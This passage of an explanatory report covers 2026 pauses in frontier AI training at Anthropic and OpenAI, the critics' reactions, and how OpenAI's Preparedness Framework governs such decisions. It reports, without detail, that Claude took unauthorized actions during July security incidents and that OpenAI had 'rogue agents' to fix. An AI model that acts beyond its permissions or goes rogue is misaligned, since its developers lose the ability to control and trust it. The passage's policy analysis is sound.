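After its own security incidents in July, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, while some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. The company also moved pretraining researchers to security work, which may have slowed pretraining, but it did not announce a pretraining pause.

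*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judges this pause to be smaller than OpenAI's. It is closer to a rule restricting training by domain, because training can continue in every environment the developer considers safe. Such a rule works well if the danger lies in what the model can reach from a particular environment, but less well if training in the permitted environments also improves the skills that made the others dangerous.

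### Voluntary, self-judged and short

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and proposed the compute accounting described earlier, thought a voluntary pause by one company was far too little. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), he called for governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

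OpenAI partly agrees. Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this sort of pacing across companies and countries. He and more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary.

The pause was voluntary, but OpenAI was following its existing *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. No outside body has to agree. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it, so even readers who knew the old rules could not be sure which standard the company would use next.

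Outsiders therefore had little way to check whether the new safeguards were good enough. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) describes online critics who suspected the pause was marketing, or feared that other companies would use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI paused for either reason. It said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research, and it brought in outside groups to review the July incident. But those reviews covered what had gone wrong, and gave no one outside the company a veto over restarting the large run.

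A two-week pause allows very little time to solve alignment, but it may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the decision and argued for "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

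OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that the company won't last long if its products are unreliable, so it had to fix its rogue agents anyway. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman responded to doubts about his priorities by saying that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

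### What the decision implies about further training

OpenAI had relied heavily on post-training for its progress since 2024. Its decision to hold back the largest reinforcement learning run suggests that it expected more of this training to produce a model it could not yet safely manage. The decision is good evidence of what one well-informed developer believed, because the delay was expensive and OpenAI knew far more about its models than outsiders did.

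The episode is much weaker evidence about domain fine-tuning. OpenAI has not said what tasks the large run contained, and a flagship model's training normally covers many fields. Its August tests found large advances in coding and cybersecurity, but the company did not say whether Astra's cybersecurity skills came from ordinary coding practice or from direct training on cybersecurity. It also hasn't said how much of Astra's ability came from pretraining.
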